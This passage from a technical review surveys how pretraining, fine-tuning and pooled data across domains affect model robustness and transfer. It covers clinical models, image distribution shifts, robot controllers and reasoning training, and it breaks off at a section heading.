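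Specialised models do best on tasks that depend on private data. Jiang, Sangwon and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained the Lang1 models on 80 billion tokens of records from NYU Langone and 627 billion from the Internet. After fine-tuning, the version with 1 billion weights beat general models up to 70 times its size. The general models were fine-tuned too, which makes the comparison fairer than most. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* found that a tiny network trained on one hospital's data sorted patients' requests better than models with 7 billion weights, but those models had no training on the task. Lang1 is also a large-scale example of early mixing, since 11% of its pretraining data was clinical text. However, the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from mixing the records in early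 and how much from having them at all.

Private data can also give an advantage outside medicine. In *RedOne*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted general models to the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu through further pretraining, fine-tuning and training on preferred answers. The 7-billion-weight RedOne averaged 66.9 on eight social-network tasks, compared with 52.9 for its base model and 62.2 for Qwen-Max, the best of the larger general models. However, RedOne had been fine-tuned on several of the same kinds of task, such as choosing hashtags, while the general models were given only instructions. The gains were also uneven. Adaptation lowered the 7-billion-weight model's score on a task concerning gender from 88.1 to 70.5, and GPT-4o translated posts slightly better than the 32-billion-weight RedOne.

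## Which kinds of failure pretraining repairs

Most of the researchers above fine-tuned their models on data from the target domain. But labelled target data is often unavailable, and a hospital has to use a model that a developer pretrained broadly and then fine-tuned on data from another hospital. Whether pretraining makes such a model more reliable at the new hospital depends on why the model would otherwise fail there.

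Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, tested two causes of failure separately. Their rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, but not with biases in that data. Night-time photographs, for instance, are unfamiliar to a model fine-tuned on daytime ones. Biased data can make a model fail even on familiar inputs, because the model learns a spurious correlation. If most cats in the fine-tuning photographs are indoors and most dogs are outdoors, a model that relies on the background will do badly wherever the pattern reverses, even though its training data included some outdoor cats and indoor dogs.

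### Robustness beyond higher ordinary accuracy

Models that are more accurate in their source domain, where their fine-tuning data comes from, are usually more accurate elsewhere too. When researchers train many models from scratch on one dataset and test them on another, the two accuracies often follow a line:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, which makes the relationship straighter. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". A model's effective robustness is its target accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts.

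As an invented example, let a = 1 and b = −0.5. A model trained from scratch with 84% source accuracy should then have about 69% target accuracy. If a pretrained model has 84% source accuracy and 75% target accuracy, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points. A pretrained model with 90% source accuracy and 78% target accuracy has zero effective robustness because it lies on the line, but its target accuracy is still 9 points higher than the first model's. Pretraining can therefore improve target accuracy even when effective robustness is zero.

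Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared 78 networks trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 networks pretrained on other data and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes, but none had more than 1.80 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a set of photographs designed to resemble the original. The largest pretrained network had 1 billion weights and had learned from 2 billion captioned images, so more pretraining of the same kind seems unlikely to help much.

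### Why the starting weights can matter

To explain the difference, Cohen-Wang and colleagues analysed logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and converts the sum into a probability. Each training step changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs. If one measurement is always zero in the fine-tuning data, its weight never changes. More generally, they proved that

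final weights = part fixed by the fine-tuning data + part of the starting weights at right angles to all the fine-tuning inputs

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from a shadow on the X-ray, a mark left by the X-ray machine, and a reading from a new scanner that the fine-tuning hospital doesn't own. The hospital's data determines the weights on the shadow and the mark, whatever their pretrained values. If the mark is correlated with pneumonia at that hospital, pretraining can't stop the model from using it. The weight on the scanner reading keeps its pretrained value, which is useful if the pretraining hospitals had such scanners.

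The proof requires a loss with a minimum. If the model can classify its training data perfectly, no minimum exists, because larger weights always lower the loss further. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly, and Anguita and colleagues' analysis shows that the starting weights can then influence which inputs a network uses, even among those in the fine-tuning data. The proof is therefore a reason to expect the rule of thumb to hold, but only experiments can show whether it does for large networks.

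### Artificial shifts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues altered ImageNet in four ways. They fine-tuned two pretrained networks, including CLIP, which had learned to match web images with their captions. As a baseline, they trained a network of the same design from scratch and tested it at different points in training.

| Shift | Fine-tuning images | Test images | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
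| Misleading tint | Half have a colour specific to their class, half a random colour | All have a random colour | Close to zero |
| Class frequencies | 500 classes are common, 500 are rare | The rare classes are common | Close to zero |
| New tint | No added colour | All have a random colour | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The misleading tint and the new tint are useful to compare because the test images have the same random colours in both cases. Pretraining made the network more robust to colours that were absent from fine-tuning, but not to colours it had learned to use as a clue during fine-tuning.

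Changing how common the misleading tint was made little difference, except when 90% of the fine-tuning images had their class's colour. The pretrained networks then showed some effective robustness. Randomly coloured images were so rare in that case that they were almost unfamiliar, and a pretrained network may learn more from a few exceptions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a similar finding for language models. Pretraining can therefore help a little with a spurious correlation if the training data contains a few counterexamples.

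Very light fine-tuning also preserved some robustness to the misleading tint, because CLIP could already classify the images before seeing the biased data. But it generally lowered accuracy on both source and target images, so a developer choosing settings by source accuracy would not have picked it.

### Real images, familiar and unfamiliar

Real shifts usually mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs. To separate the two, Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet pictures from those in each of three other collections. They counted a picture as familiar if, by the classifier's estimate, it was at least a fifth as likely to occur in ImageNet as in its own collection.

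On ImageNet Sketch and on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and cartoons, the pretrained networks had much higher effective robustness on the unfamiliar pictures than on the familiar ones. The unfamiliar pictures are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues reweighted the pictures to make the two groups equally difficult, the difference shrank but remained large.

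The familiar groups were small, with 588 pictures from ImageNet-R and 162 from ImageNet Sketch. ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well, because pretraining gave almost no effective robustness on the 8,080 of its 10,000 photographs that the classifier counted as unfamiliar. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that these photographs look much like ImageNet's and are just harder. That is plausible, but it means that a classifier's ability to tell two datasets apart doesn't show that pretraining will help, just as it doesn't show how much a model's error will rise.

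They also combined pretraining with a method for correcting bias. The models classified satellite images from 2016 and 2017 after training on images from 2002 to 2012, and accuracy was measured in the world region where it was lowest. The correction retrained only the final layer, giving every region equal total weight. Pretraining and the correction each helped, mostly on different images, and using both helped most. However, the data for retraining the final layer came from outside the training distribution, so some of the correction's benefit may have come from new kinds of image rather than the equal weights.

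"Unfamiliar" here means missing from the fine-tuning data. The billions of web images used to pretrain a network probably include many drawings, so its success on sketches may depend on them. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We* (2023) found that even a mild shift could reduce the accuracy of CLIP models far more than that of models trained from scratch if that kind of shift was rare in the pretraining data.

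Pretraining can also introduce a weakness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which does not. Adding tennis balls to the pictures disrupted this network much more than one trained only on CIFAR-10. A hospital expecting a new type of scanner would therefore probably benefit more from a pretraining pool that includes images from such scanners than from a larger pool without them.

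### Fine-tuning on 64 unbiased photographs

If pretraining handles unfamiliar inputs, the fine-tuning data doesn't need to cover every kind of case and can be small enough for someone to remove its biases by hand. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this idea with CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of women but only 2% of men are blond. A network trained to recognise blond hair can use a person's sex as a clue and then tend to miss blond men. They measured accuracy separately for blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men, and reported the lowest of the four.

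They built the unbiased dataset as follows:

1. Take photographs of women only.
2. Use an image-editing program to turn blond hair brown or black, and other hair blond.
3. Keep only the changes within the hair, because the program often altered skin or eye colour too.
4. Include both the original and the edited photograph, so that each face appears once with each label.

Age, face shape and background then give no information about the label. Fine-tuning CLIP on 64 of these pictures gave high overall accuracy and high effective robustness in the worst group, while fine-tuning it on all of CelebA gave very little effective robustness. Networks trained from scratch on the unbiased pictures were also robust for their accuracy, but they were much less accurate, even with many more pictures.

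Although the unbiased set contained no men, the pretrained network transferred from women to men better than networks trained from scratch did. This supports the idea that pretraining and unbiased data solve different problems. An unedited set of 64 women, half of them blond, also worked well, though the edited set worked better.

Hair colour is an unusually easy case because it is visible in one part of the picture, an editing program can change it, and the researchers knew which clue to remove. They also chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 datasets drawn from a pool of 16,000 pictures, which a developer with only 64 pictures could not do.

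Pneumonia is much harder to recognise than blond hair, and nobody can reliably add it to a healthy X-ray with a text instruction. But a hospital could fine-tune a model on a small set of X-rays from one machine, with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, so that the machine's marks could not predict disease. Compton and colleagues found that balancing disease rates between hospitals often helped but meant discarding useful images. Pretraining might reduce the harm from losing those images, though the hair experiment didn't test this.

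### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Fine-tuning can also damage what pretraining provided. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard explanation. It divides a network into a feature extractor, which turns an input into internal features, and a final layer, which combines those features into an answer. Pretraining supplies the features, but the final layer usually starts with random weights because the task is new.

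The damage then happens in four steps:

1. The random final layer gives wrong answers, so the loss is high.
2. Training lowers the loss by changing the final layer and the features at the same time.
3. The features change most for inputs like those in the fine-tuning data, and less for other inputs.
4. The final layer adapts to the changed features, so it gives wrong answers for inputs whose features have changed less.

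Suppose, as an invented example, that the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and that x₂ is always 0 in the source domain. The network computes v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). Pretraining has found the perfect feature, x₁ + x₂, so b₁ and b₂ start at 1. The final layer's weight, v, starts at 0 and only has to reach 2.

Fine-tuning can fit the source data with any v and b₁ whose product is 2. If it updates both in very small steps, it ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Because x₂ is always 0, b₂ stays at 1. The network is right for every source case, but when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it outputs 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early would not help, since v is even smaller earlier in training. If fine-tuning updates only v, it reaches v = 2, and the network is right everywhere.

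The mechanism applies only when the pretrained features are good and the target domain differs from the fine-tuning data. If the features are poor, changing them may do more good than harm.

### Training the final layer first

A simple remedy is to train only the final layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, v is already 2 when full fine-tuning starts, so the loss is zero and the features do not change. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten target datasets without training on any of them. The table gives accuracy for the six target datasets outside the ImageNet family, but the averages also include the ImageNet tests.

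| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | All weights | Final layer only | Final layer, then all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A close copy of CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another photograph collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Some types of animal | Other types of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Some examples of 30 broad categories | Other examples of those categories | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
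| Sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images of North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Average, source domains | | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Average, ten target datasets | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning all weights from the start raised average source accuracy by about 2 points compared with training only the final layer, but lowered target accuracy by about 7. Training the final layer first, then all weights, avoided most of this trade-off. Kumar and colleagues also gave full fine-tuning an advantage by choosing its stopping point and learning rate on the target test data, but its target accuracy still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the final layer alone.

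Their measurements of the features support the mechanism less strongly. In the animal test, full fine-tuning moved source-image features only 13% further than target-image features, whereas in the theory's simplest case some features change and others stay fixed. Training the final layer first made both movements nearly 20 times smaller, as the theory predicts. With a weaker pretrained network, full fine-tuning did better than training only the final layer in the target domain too, at 71% against 66%.

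The theory also helps explain why freezing most of a network worked badly for the intensive-care and car models described earlier. Their developers fine-tuned and tested them in the same domain, where adapting the features usually helps.

Another remedy averages each weight's values before and after fine-tuning. It requires a pretrained model that can already do the task, as CLIP can when given written descriptions of the classes. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, averaging can help even when the fine-tuning data is biased, because the original model never trained on that data. Training the final layer first did not help in their tests with misleading tints and changed class frequencies. It protects the features, but the final layer still learns the spurious correlation.

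These remedies date from 2021 and 2022, and stronger pretrained networks haven't solved the problem. *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on a narrower dataset still reduces robustness elsewhere, and that a large pretraining dataset doesn't always prevent this. It also notes that methods that update less of the network typically do worse on the fine-tuning task than full fine-tuning.

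### Longer pretraining can make weights more fragile

More pretraining usually improves a language model, but it can also make the model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion weights, from different points in its pretraining. They trained each version to follow instructions and chose its learning rate separately.

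Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning on one set of instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% lower on a reasoning test. Its overall performance fell to the level of the 1.5-trillion-token version. When the model was instead fine-tuned to answer questions about images, longer pretraining did not reduce its score on that task, but the model lost more of its other abilities.

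All these versions came from one training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as length of pretraining. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained separate models of 15 to 90 million weights for different lengths of time, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

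Longer pretraining improves the starting model, but it also makes each change to the weights during fine-tuning more damaging. Once the damage grows faster than the improvement, further pretraining makes the final model worse. Smaller weight changes delay this point, but they can prevent the model from learning the new task. This pattern fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that networks become less able to adapt as pretraining goes on.

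The evidence doesn't show that today's large models have passed this point. OLMo-1B got worse beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, but a version with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion. If the threshold grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is only a guess, the larger model would reach it at roughly 17 trillion tokens. Some developers do train models of that size for that long. A developer with access to several checkpoints from a model's pretraining can check for the problem by fine-tuning an earlier one as well as the last and comparing the results.

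### When accuracy in one domain mispredicts another

Source accuracy alone may not be enough to choose a model, but accuracy on the line still explains many apparent gains in robustness. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures with gradually increasing changes and found that larger networks lost less accuracy. But in one family of networks, after removing the effect of accuracy on unchanged pictures, the correlation between size and accuracy on changed pictures was −0.358. Larger networks in that family were more robust because they were more accurate on unchanged pictures, and their size brought no further benefit.

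The same regularity can make separate tests look like stronger evidence than they are. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that language models with higher source scores tend to score higher in many target domains, so two target scores can rise together only because both follow the source score. The paper therefore uses partial correlation, which measures the relationship left after removing the source score's effect. If each target score has a correlation of 0.9 with the source score, and the two target scores have a correlation of 0.81 with each other, their partial correlation is zero. Scoring higher in one of those domains than the source score predicts would then be no evidence of doing so in the other.

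The linear relationship between source accuracy and accuracy under shift can fail when developers change how they fine-tune, as Kumar and colleagues' tests showed, or when the training data is strongly biased. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues made half of the ImageNet classes very rare in training, source accuracy became a poor guide to accuracy on data with the class frequencies reversed. Their main tests used only shifts where the relationship held well, because effective robustness has little meaning without it, so their rule of thumb has less support for shifts where the relationship is weak.

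A good linear fit can also mislead. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) warns that predictions of target performance can be spurious when models train on tables converted into uncurated text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text). The usual check is the line's R², but useless models can produce a high R². Suppose 70% of patients survive at one hospital and 80% at another. Models that predict survival for everyone score 70% and 80%, and models that predict death for everyone score 30% and 20%. A straight line fits these results perfectly, even though none of the models uses patient information.

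## Interference between pooled languages, robots and reasoning tasks

A model trained on pooled data can do worse than a model trained on a single domain, even when its inputs reveal the domain and all its training data is correct. The domains share one set of weights, and the network may be too small to fit every domain well. A change to the weights that lowers the loss in one domain may raise it in another.

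### Limited capacity and conflicting gradients

The tiny network described earlier could not store two different phone books because it lacked the capacity. No training method could have fixed this without a larger network.

Harm from opposing updates is easier to see with numbers. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, set by the learning rate. Take an invented network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, which both start at 0:

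loss in domain A = (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²

loss in domain B = (w₁ + 2)² + (w₂ − 1)²

Both domains need w₂ = 1, but A needs w₁ = 1 and B needs w₁ = −2. At the start, A's gradient is (−2, −2) and B's is (4, −2). The table uses a learning rate of 0.1.

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Loss in A | Loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| One step on A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 5.48 |
| One step on B | −0.4 | 0.2 | 2.60 | 3.20 |
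| One step on the average of both | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.85 | 4.25 |
| Many steps on the average of both | −0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The effect of a small step on A is roughly

change in B's loss ≈ −learning rate × (A's gradient · B's gradient)

The dot product multiplies the gradients weight by weight and adds the results, which gives (−2 × 4) + (−2 × −2) = −4. The formula therefore predicts a rise of 0.40 in B's loss, close to the actual 0.48. Researchers often divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients to get their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction) and is −0.32 here.

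Pooled training lowers the average loss from 3.5 to 2.25 but raises A's loss. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this increase.

When pooled training converges, the gradients from the two domains sum to zero. Either both are zero and the network fits both domains, or they are equal and opposite and the weights are a compromise. Here, a third weight would remove the compromise. If each domain had its own w₁ and they shared w₂, both losses could reach zero, and data from each domain would still help to find w₂. Gradients can also conflict while training is moving toward weights that suit both domains, and that conflict may only slow training down.

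### Adding languages to a model

Large-scale multilingual training gave early evidence that a model's size limits how many languages it can learn well. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on 7 to 100 languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little training text, but adding more lowered performance in every language. Average accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. The researchers called this decline the "curse of multilinguality". A wider network trained on 30 languages matched the original trained on 7, but an even wider one trained on 100 still fell short.

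Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model must grow to handle more languages in *ATLAS*, a scaling law based on 774 training runs. To double the number of languages without raising the loss, a developer needs about 1.18 times as many weights and 1.66 times as much total text. Each language needs only 83% as much text as before, so training on the languages together helps each one as long as the model grows. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times text, so it almost doubles. Training a second model for the new languages would bring total compute to about the same level, but the developer would then have to maintain two models instead of one that is 18% larger.

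The choice of added languages also matters. Transfer was usually stronger between languages that share a script or a family. For example, Norwegian gained most from Swedish and German, and Malay from Indonesian.

### Clumsy data from robots with different bodies

Robots can have different numbers of joints, and the same motor command can move two bodies differently. Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, tested pooling data from 16 simulated walking robots: nine quadrupeds, six bipeds and one hexapod. A single network controlled all of them and received a description of each robot's body.

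The network learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed record of past actions and rewards. This method gives more weight to actions that turned out better than expected, so it can learn from poor attempts, whereas imitation learning copies everything in the record. Each robot had a million recorded steps. A fully trained controller produced all the steps in the good data, while 70% of those in the poor data came from early in the controller's training.

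The table gives the rewards for eight of the robots and the average for all 16.

| Robot | Legs | Good data, alone | Good data, pooled | Poor data, alone | Poor data, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Unitree Go1 | 4 | 54.0 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 40.1 |
| Badger | 4 | 53.0 | 52.9 | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| Unitree A1 | 4 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 14.6 | 27.4 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
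| Unitree G1 | 2 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| Robotis OP3 | 2 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 102.6 | 98.3 |
| Cassie | 2 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Average of 16 | | 63.3 | 63.4 | 39.4 | 37.6 |

With good data, one network controlled all 16 robots as well as 16 separate networks did, so it had enough capacity to control them all. With poor data, pooling helped four quadrupeds that had failed to learn alone, but it made two humanoids that had learned well alone perform badly. The other ten robots' scores changed by less than 7 points. Excluding the two humanoids, pooling raised the average score from 35.5 to 42.4.

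Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to conflicting gradients. The share of robot pairs with opposing gradients grew as they added poor data and more varied bodies, and robots with similar bodies tended to have better-aligned gradients. They also report a correlation of 0.815 between a robot's average alignment with the others and its gain from pooling, but this is weak evidence because it covers only the six robots whose rewards changed by more than 10 points. The four-legged ANYmal B had the lowest average alignment of all 16 robots but lost almost nothing from pooling.

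Changing the training gives better evidence. The researchers sorted the robots into groups with similar bodies and updated the controller for one group at a time. This raised the average reward on the poor data from 37.6 with ordinary pooling to 52.0. Almost half of that gain may come from the extra updates, since ungrouped training with the same number of updates reached 44.2. Random groups scored 38.7, and groups based mainly on the number of legs scored 34.5, which was worse than ordinary pooling. The successful grouping also took account of where the joints were and how the motors behaved.

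PCGrad, an existing method, removes the part of each domain's gradient that opposes another's. In the two-weight example, a single pooled step with PCGrad would lower both losses slightly more, but the method couldn't produce weights that suit both domains. On the poor data, PCGrad raised the average reward by only 7%, while grouping by body raised it by 34%. PCGrad should probably have done better if opposing gradients were the whole problem.

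Pretraining on other robots can help a robot learn even when sharing a final controller with them would harm its performance. Abe and colleagues pretrained networks on all but one robot, then trained them on the remaining one. Pooled training had severely degraded control of the G1 humanoid, but networks pretrained on the other robots learned to control it faster than networks trained from scratch.

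### A larger pool of robot arms

In one controlled comparison on robot arms, the smallest pool of pretraining data gave the best results. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, studied networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Every network started with a pretrained vision and language model. They pretrained it on demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from many robots, and repeated the pretraining with increasing amounts of data added from other sources. They then fine-tuned each network on two sets of simulated tasks.

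| Robot data in pretraining | Success on 24 kitchen tasks (RoboCasa) | Success on LIBERO tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 81.9% |
| Open X-Embodiment | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| The above and other real robots | 48.8% | 84.0% |
| The above and simulated robots | 49.6% | 83.7% |
| The above and data recorded as joint angles | 50.0% | 84.5% |

Wang and colleagues call these drops in performance negative transfer, but every pool still gave better results than no robot data, so the added sources only reduced the benefit. This may be partly because they took up training time. The full pool holds about 180 million recorded moments, while the training schedule covers about 61 million, so new sources would displace some of the Open X-Embodiment data. In the airflow models, much of the harm from pooling disappeared with longer training, but this comparison doesn't test whether that would help here.

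On a real robot arm, all the pretrained networks clearly beat the one without robot data, and adding the simulated robots lowered the score on three of four tasks. The operators didn't know which network they were running, which makes bias less likely, but each network was tested only ten times on each task.

The coordinates used to record movements also affect whether pooling helps. If coordinates are relative to the room, the same grasp has different numbers on robots that stand in different places. Coordinates relative to the gripper remove much of that difference. On LIBERO, pretraining on the full pool lowered success from 84.4% to 83.5% with one version of room coordinates, a small case of true negative transfer. With gripper coordinates, it raised success from 81.9% to 84.5%, but this was still below the 85.0% that a network without robot pretraining reached with another version of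 room coordinates. The advantage of pretraining with gripper coordinates is clearer on the kitchen tasks, because no network without robot pretraining scored above 45.1% there.

### Matching demonstrations across robots

More varied data helps with some differences between robots but hardly at all with others. In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) varied the camera position, the robot's appearance, and the shape of its arm and gripper. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on demonstrations from other robots and 50 demonstrations from the target robot. The target robot's demonstrations did not show the task they tested.

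Greater variety in cameras and appearance raised success by 17 points on average, but greater variety in arms and grippers raised it only from 42% to 44%. For arms and grippers, matching the demonstrations worked much better. Success was about 23 points higher when two robots did the same task in the same scene with similar movements than when the demonstrations were unmatched.

A likely reason is that unmatched demonstrations differ in both task and body, so the network can't easily separate their effects on movement. A matched pair holds the task fixed. The paper also recommends choosing bodies close to the target's, but its results give little support for this. With matched movements, success was 62% with targeted bodies and 64% with varied ones.

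Replacing part of an unmatched Open X-Embodiment sample with matched data raised success by an average of 19% in simulation. The paper reports the gain on real robots as 22.5% in one place and 25% in another, based on tests from only five random starting arrangements. Collecting matched data requires staging the same scene for two robots, so each demonstration takes more work than adding one from an existing collection.

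### Gains from human video

Recordings of people are another possible source of training data for robots. In *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network to predict hand movements in such recordings, then moved its central layers into a network controlling a simulated robot arm and fine-tuned that network on 20 tasks. They trained each version three times.

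| Human recordings in pretraining | Average success |
|---|---|
| All 40,000 | 50.0% |
| All 40,000, with eight times as many updates | 50.3% |
| 5,000 chosen to suit the robot tasks | 54.3% |
| 5,000 chosen at random | 53.7% |
| 5,000 with the lowest loss under an earlier model | 46.4% |
| 1,250 chosen to suit the robot tasks | 50.3% |
| 1,250 chosen at random | 49.9% |

Recordings were selected if their gradients pointed in the same direction as the gradients from robot demonstrations. The 5,000 recordings chosen this way beat the full pool by 4.3 points, but a random 5,000 beat it by 3.7. Almost all of the gain therefore came with the smaller size, which would not have been clear without the random sample.

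It isn't clear why a smaller pool would be better. With the same number of updates, the network trains on each of 5,000 recordings about eight times as often, but training on the full pool for eight times as many updates matched that repetition and gained only 0.3 points. The advantage may also be chance, because success varied by several points between repeats. The 95% interval for the advantage of chosen over random recordings runs from −13 to +14 points.

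The main comparison doesn't include a network without pretraining on the human recordings, so it doesn't show how much the recordings help overall. A side experiment on six tasks does include one. Pretraining raised success by 6.4 points in one repeat and 2.3 in the other. When the robot had to locate objects by camera instead of receiving their positions as numbers, pretraining lowered success by 11.9 points in one repeat and raised it by 3.4 in the other.

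### Reasoning domains with and without plenty of pretraining data

Developers improve a language model's reasoning by having it attempt questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A common method, GRPO, scores each answer as

(its reward − the average reward for that question) / the standard deviation of those rewards

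If one of four answers is right, the right one scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are right or all are wrong, every answer scores 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) applied this to six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights either on 3,000 questions from a single domain or on all 18,000 questions from the six domains together.

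| Tested on | Effect of training on other domains | Effect of training on its own domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code, science | Clear gains, mainly on easier tests | Gains |
| Logic, simulation, tables | Little gain | Most of the improvement |

Cheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from pretraining. The Qwen models had probably already learned a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice at reasoning could help them use it. They had been trained on fewer logic grids and had to learn how to solve them.

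A test with repeated attempts partly supports this. On a hard mathematics exam, the original 7-billion-weight model caught up with the trained one when each had 64 attempts per problem, so training had mostly helped the model find, in fewer attempts, answers it could already reach. On logic grids, the trained models solved puzzles that the original models didn't solve even with many attempts. The larger trained model also kept its advantage over its original on the mathematics exam, so the pattern depends on model size as well as the task.

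Difficulty could explain some of the same results. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores on the easier tests but did little for the hardest, although pretraining data covers both subjects well. Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how much of each domain the pretraining data contained, so they can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of pretraining coverage.

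Training on harder questions can also make transfer worse. Keeping only the harder mathematics questions raised the score on one competition test from 52.1 to 58.4 but lowered the score on a basic programming test from 82.3 to 73.1.

Training on all six domains matched or beat training on the target domain alone, with little sign of interference. But the comparison favours the mixture, which had six times as many questions. The researchers also kept the version of each model with the best average score across all the tests, which may not be a single-domain model's best version for its own domain.

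In a larger run on the full 92,000 questions, the 7-billion-weight model averaged 43.3 over 17 tests, compared with 35.4 for the best rival trained from the same starting model. On a standard mathematics test, however, it scored 77.3, while a model specialized in mathematics scored 87.0.

### Why puzzles lose from pooling

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found clearer interference. They trained the same 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, separately and together. The table gives average scores for each domain and over all seven tests. The code score in the last row follows from the other averages in that row.

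| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 |
| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

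Training on mathematics, code and puzzles together gave the best overall average and the best mathematics score. The puzzle score was highest after training on puzzles alone, and every added domain lowered it. The code score fell to 44.9 after training on mathematics and puzzles together, far below its score after training on either one alone. Including code in the training data prevented that loss.

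Part of the loss on puzzles may come from less training on them. Training on puzzles alone used 25 passes through the data, while any mixture that included mathematics used the mathematics settings, with 12 passes. Puzzles were also the smallest of the three collections. Cheng and colleagues used equal numbers of questions from each domain, which may help explain why they found so little interference.

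The domain averages also hide differences between tests, since training on one task can do little for another in the same subject. About 70% of the gain from mathematics training came from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, on which the original model scored 1. Training on ordinary mathematics problems raised the score on a standard mathematics test from 56.4 to 76.0 but left Countdown at 0.

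Some apparent interference comes from the format of questions or answers. After training on code, the model often answered other questions in a form that the marking program couldn't read. In a separate test, an instruction-tuned model that was then trained on puzzles scored 73.2 on mathematics with the template used in training but 1.8 with another, so the low score didn't mean it had lost its mathematical ability. A drop after training on another domain shows a loss of ability only if the model can still handle the question format and the marking program can still read the answer.

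The effect of code training also depends on the starting model. It lowered the original model's standard mathematics score from 56.4 to 50.8 but raised the instruction-trained version's score from 69.0 to 72.0.

### Learning how often to train on each domain

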